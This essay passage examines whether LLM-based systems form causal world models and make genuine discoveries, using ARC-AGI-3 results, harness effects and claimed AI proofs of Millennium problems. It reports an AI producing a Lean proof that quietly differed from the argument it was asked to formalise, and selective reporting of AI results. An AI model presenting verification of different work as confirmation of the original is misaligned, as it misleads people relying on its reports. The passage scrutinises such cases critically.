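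The theorems are, if anything, a problem for sceptics. If a system built on an LLM turned out to have the robust competence the theorems describe, it would follow that the system had learned the causal model, however it was trained. A sceptic who cites the theorems to defend the first premise would then have to give up the second.

The 2024 theorem also requires the agent to cope with new conditions without learning anything under them. People in an unfamiliar place can look around, try things and find out how it works. A system that did this well would need to know how to form a causal model quickly, rather than know every model in advance.

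### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a practical test of that ability. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and described its design in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers allowed only ideas that people pick up very early, such as objects, symmetry, bouncing and things that pursue goals. They excluded words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

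ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 110 of them private and deliberately unlike the public ones. The foundation tried each candidate game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

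The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each completed level, it is

(human actions / player's actions)²,

where the human figure comes from a middling performer among those who finished the level. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%, and one that takes 20 gets 25%. This penalises trying everything, which would otherwise be a way to win without forming a model. In an early trial with fewer games, the winning program mostly learned which actions changed the picture and searched among those. It scored 12.58%.

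A score of 62.7% could therefore mean either that a system finished every level using about 26% more actions than the human standard, or that it matched the standard on some levels and failed the rest.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best system was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results from September.

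| System | Score on private games, standard harness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep the notes it writes, but not its private reasoning. When OpenAI studied GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, it found that the model had to work out the game again from scratch before every move. The model could see a list of past moves with short comments, but not the plans behind them, and the oldest moves disappeared as the list grew. OpenAI changed the settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

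ARC Prize then tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which has similar features. It ran Astra with each harness at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra gained far more from keeping its earlier work than from thinking harder about each move. With the standard harness, Astra even did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps without private reasoning it put more of its thinking into the notes it could keep, though nobody has shown this. TNW also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with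 Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large rise.

The harness results change how we should read the early failures. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also struggle to learn a game, and we would not conclude that they couldn't understand it. But a harness can also supply the understanding itself. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built around a few public games. On another game it scored 0.0% either way. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter because it preserves the model's own work and adds no strategy for the games.

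Later, Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claimed 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so a high self-reported score means little unless the games were new to whoever built the harness.

### How Astra worked out the rules

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that recent models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they work that out, to play about as efficiently as people. Success therefore depends mostly on finding the rules, which is the part of the task that most resembles discovering why things happen.

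Astra's notes are more direct evidence of a model than its score. Astra used its own compact notation to record where objects were, which control moved which part, and what to do next. One note listed a sequence of parts to lengthen and shorten. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added combat rules and a program for guards on patrol. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Astra was intervening, building a model from the results and testing that model, which is close to what Pearl wanted from an "automated scientist", though in a far simpler world.

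In the games, an action in a given situation always has the same result. Nayebi notes that in such a world, learning the transition probabilities is the same as learning the rule that produces each outcome. A player who knows the rule can work out what would have happened after a different move, so the gap between interventions and counterfactuals disappears. The gap remains in medicine and engineering, where cases differ in hidden ways.

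Success at ARC-AGI-3 does not meet the conditions of the theorems either, because they require an agent to achieve many different goals in each environment, and each level of a game has only one. A player can win without learning what half of the objects do. After a win, a stronger test would set a new goal that depends on the objects the player did not need, or change one rule and measure how quickly the player notices.

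Practice could also explain the scores. The private games rule out memorised solutions, but a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used those tests' colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt did not mention it. If Astra had practised on similar games, its models of the new ones would still be real, but the case that it could also model an unfamiliar hospital or factory would be weaker.

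The results also don't show that prediction alone is enough. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest models without added reasoning still did poorly in March 2026 even on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's puzzle test from 2019. Astra scored 96.7% without private reasoning, but it had already been through a great deal of post-training. A sceptic can therefore still argue that next-token prediction by itself does not produce this ability, but it is much harder to argue that LLMs as developers now build them lack it.

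The remaining difference between Astra and people is cost. Only moves in the game count towards the score, so a system isn't penalized for long computation between them. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games in the set, while human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each they solved. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Astra meets that definition on these games only if efficiency is measured in moves. ARC Prize accepts that Astra met the standard it had set for building causal world models, but it does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

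## Whether models can find explanations nobody has given

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but the game's designers already knew them. Deutsch's universal explainers are supposed to come up with explanations that nobody has had before. Companies claimed many AI discoveries in 2026, but the word "discovery" covers three achievements. One is a *new true result*, such as a theorem that nobody had proved. Another is a *new explanation* of facts that people already knew, as when Newton's theory of gravitation explained Kepler's ellipses. The third is finding a *new problem* worth solving, as Einstein did when he decided that the equal fall of heavy and light objects needed a deeper reason. The evidence is far better for new true results than for either of the others, and most of it comes from mathematics.

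### A proof that checks and a proof that explains

Many philosophers distinguish proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that only show that it is true. Marc Lange uses the example of a calculator keypad, with 7, 8 and 9 in the top row, 4, 5 and 6 below, and 1, 2 and 3 at the bottom. Typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321 or 951159. There are 16 such numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37.

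One proof is to do the 16 divisions, starting with 123321 = 37 × 3,333. Every step is correct, but the result still looks like a coincidence. Another proof starts from the fact that the digits in each line change by equal steps. If they are a, a + d and a + 2d, the six-digit number is

111,111a + 12,210d = 37 × (3,003a + 330d).

This proof also applies to numbers that are not on the keypad. The digits 1, 3 and 5 have equal steps, so 37 must divide 135531. The digits 1, 2 and 4 have unequal steps, and dividing 124421 by 37 leaves a remainder of 27. Someone who knew only the 16 divisions would have to divide each new number to find out. Philosophers disagree about what makes a proof explanatory, but by Woodward's what-if test the formula, unlike the divisions, explains the pattern.

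Lean would accept both proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to check that an argument has no gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. If the kernel accepts a proof, we have excellent reason to believe the theorem as the code states it. Somebody still has to confirm that the code states the right theorem, and the check doesn't show whether the proof is more like the formula or the 16 divisions.

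### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased model had found such a flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said the proof, if it held up, would be by far the most important an AI model had yet produced.

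By OpenAI's account, its staff chose the problem after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that some do not. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, a coding agent, to gather each group's most useful ideas for the next prompts. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean and verifying it.

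The staff therefore organised the search but seem to have left the mathematics to the agents. However, the rumours turned out to be about Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a different version of the problem, without viscosity. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the worry that researchers cannot safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

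The solution offers some explanation of how a breakdown is possible. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, speeding up as it shrinks. The equations' terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity grow enormously but nearly cancel, so a smooth outside force can make up the difference. This leaves open whether a breakdown can happen without that force. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed in a 79-page paper that it can. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which their proof depends.

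### The paper and the code

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof both as a paper and as Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two do not match. At one point the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say that the code therefore cannot be used to confirm the paper's proof, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

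They demonstrate the danger with a theorem from school algebra, that

x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The false factorisation gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression is actually 1. Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A student who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

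OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. That is possible, and two proofs would be more impressive than one. But mathematicians who want to know why the fluid breaks down will read the paper, and other experts still need to check its reasoning, as they would with any proof.

### Hundreds of results at once

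On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company shared Lean versions of many proofs and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts.

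A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two needed. The company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 released, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because independent experts had not had time to check most of the rest.

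The number of failed attempts matters too. Failures on other problems don't make a proof less correct, but they help us predict how the model will do on a new question. OpenAI was less open about its failures in August, when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It said that each result had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that the company did not say how often it had spent that much without getting a result. Mathematicians also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The two theorems may still be new, even though they relied partly on other people's ideas.

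An earlier result is better evidence that a model can find valuable ideas. In May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company says the disproof has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. An argument that other people can use to solve problems it was not designed for probably contains something more general than a long list of checks. OpenAI has an interest in claiming this influence, but mathematicians can judge the claim from the papers that follow.

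The largest claim since then concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Half of another Millennium problem is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound. OpenAI announced such a proof on 26 October, and a committee of five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code, about a million lines long, addressed the right problem. The committee said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

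The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The proof therefore looks like a huge extension of a known programme, which is valuable but doesn't show that the model can find a new way of explaining something. Solving the other half of the problem might show more, because it could help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons, and Witten believes the model would have no comparable groundwork to build on.

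### True, but nobody can say why

The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. These zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The day after Alpöge released his 17 million lines of code, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. They had run several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

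Hardly anybody had doubted the Riemann Hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said, as Hindustan Times reports. Alpöge cannot yet explain why. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version that he already understood, but Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He warned that his own summary of those parts "might make zero sense". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge's result, though the most famous, is therefore weaker evidence than the October results of what a model can do alone.

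The proof may contain an explanation even though it offers none that people can follow. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize such problems because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The code may contain one of these, buried in what Alpöge calls "garbage". Anthropic later cut the code to 76,000 lines, which is encouraging if understanding is a form of compression, as Wilkenfeld holds. But deleting unused lines would also shorten the code without making the proof clearer.

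Alpöge's confusion doesn't show that Claude is confused, either. We could find out more by asking Claude about the Davenport–Heilbronn function, which has a symmetry much like that of Riemann's function but has some zeros off the line. A good explanation of the Riemann hypothesis should identify what Riemann's function has that this one lacks, and show where the proof would fail without it. If Claude could do that and then use the same idea on a problem of its own choosing, it would meet much of Hills's standard for understanding why. A Lean certificate would not show whether Claude can do either of these things.

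Some mathematicians think Alpöge should have waited. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him, comparing the proof to a volume Alpöge had found in a library of every possible book. The comparison fits in one respect, since a book can be right before anybody understands it. But it gives too little credit to the search, because nobody could have found the right volume by chance.

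### Choosing the question

People had posed all of these problems, some more than a century ago. The best example of a model changing the question also involves the Riemann hypothesis. In August a team at Anthropic told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude quickly gave up on proving or disproving it and turned to a similar-sounding question about the zeros, according to Scientific American. Anthropic describes the result as an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then worked out how it related to earlier research.

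This is modest evidence that a model can find a problem worth solving. Mathematicians teach students who are stuck to try an easier question, and the question Claude chose was close to one that people already cared about. Einstein's question about falling objects was different, because most physicists no longer saw anything to explain. Stronger evidence would be a question that a model raised without prompting and that specialists then took up for its own sake.

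Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open research questions whose answers no computer could certify. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and researchers may prefer their own way of answering a question. Still, the contrast with mathematics makes sense, because an agent with Lean can check its proofs and discard the bad ones, while an agent doing open-ended research has to judge for itself whether an experiment has answered the question.

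### An enzyme system and its first investigators

Biology has no equivalent of Lean either. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, people had found the problem and much of the evidence before Claude was involved, but Claude could still have contributed a new explanation. Suppose the researchers knew which reaction the enzymes carried out, and Claude worked out how the parts of the system made it happen. That would be a real advance, and they could test it by disabling one part and checking whether the reaction changed as Claude predicted. If the researchers had already described the mechanism in their notes, Claude would only have recognised or restated it. "Helped to discover" could describe either case, so to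 tell them apart we would need to compare what the group gave Claude with what Claude gave back.

### Laws that nobody could have memorised

Researchers can avoid disputes about credit by inventing the laws themselves. LLM-SRBench (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) has 239 problems in which a system must find a formula that fits data. Some use a familiar equation rearranged into an unfamiliar form, and others add an invented term. The best system in the original study found the right formula in only 31.5% of cases. NewtonBench (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, based on altered versions of known laws, and lets the model choose its experiments, unlike the network that was only given data on how planets move.

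To see why the choice matters, suppose that a force falls with distance as 1/rⁿ and the model has to find n. Doubling the distance divides the force by 4 if n = 2 and by 8 if n = 3. If the measured ratio is 5% too high, the estimate of n will be too high by

log₂ 1.05 ≈ 0.07.

A model that instead compares distances ten times apart will be wrong by only log₁₀ 1.05 ≈ 0.02. Good experimenters pick the wider range when they expect noise. The models in the NewtonBench study could find simple laws, but they did much worse when the systems were more complicated or the data had even slight noise. The stronger models sometimes did worse when given a tool for running code, because they settled too early on a formula that fitted reasonably well. These models are at least a year old, and the gains on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer ones would score higher.

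High scores would rule out recall of the exact formula, but they would not show that a model can find deep explanations. Gravity and light both weaken with the square of the distance, and a simple picture explains why. An influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere, and doubling the sphere's radius quadruples its area. If a tester changes the exponent to 2.5, the sphere no longer explains the law. The model can still discover how the force weakens and predict its strength at other distances, but there is no deeper reason for it to find.

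A better test would start from a hidden mechanism. For example, the force might come from particles that decay as they spread out in all directions, so that the force falls faster than 1/r² at long range. The model would have to propose the particles as well as the formula, then predict what would happen if the particles lived twice as long. Two mechanisms can produce the same formula, so the tester would need to allow an experiment that distinguishes them.

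### Relativity from old books

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on knowledge from before general relativity and testing whether it finds the theory. Einstein completed the theory in 1915. It explained why Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts, a discrepancy astronomers had known about since 1859. A model that passed the test would have found an explanation of known facts that was new relative to its training data.

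How much a model's success would prove depends on the cutoff date of its training data. Data up to the end of 1913 could include Einstein's special theory of relativity, Hermann Minkowski's geometry of space and time, and a draft of the general theory by Einstein and Marcel Grossmann. Completing the general theory from there would be remarkable mathematics, but a smaller leap than starting from the physics of 1900.

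Later knowledge can also leak into the training text. A library may date a book by its first edition when the scanned copy is a reprint with a new preface. A catalogue may contain a wrong date, and an editor's footnote can mention Einstein in the middle of a nineteenth-century treatise. Developers can catch careless mistakes by asking the finished model about penicillin or the Second World War, but a model that can't answer those questions may still have been trained on a stray page about curved space-time. Post-training can also introduce later knowledge. If present-day people or models write the examples that teach the old model to answer questions, those examples may frame physics problems in modern ways.

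The people running the test could also leak the answer, for example if a physicist picks the right theory out of 1,000 that the model produces. Picking one of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, far less than writing down the theory, but it could be the hardest part. Around 1912, Einstein considered equations very close to the final ones in his notebook, rejected them, and returned to them three years later. In a fair test, the model would choose its own best theory before anyone graded it. The testers could also ask it to predict something that the old physics gets wrong, such as how much the Sun bends passing starlight. General relativity gives about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure.

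Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1915 than developers now use, and much of it has scanning errors. The model might fail just because it was weak in general. If the training set contained no later text, success would be strong evidence against the claim that systems trained on prediction can only repeat explanations people have already given. But if the tester had asked why Mercury's orbit turns too fast, success would be weaker evidence that such systems can find their own problems. To test that, we could give the model the physics journals of the period and ask what most needed explaining.
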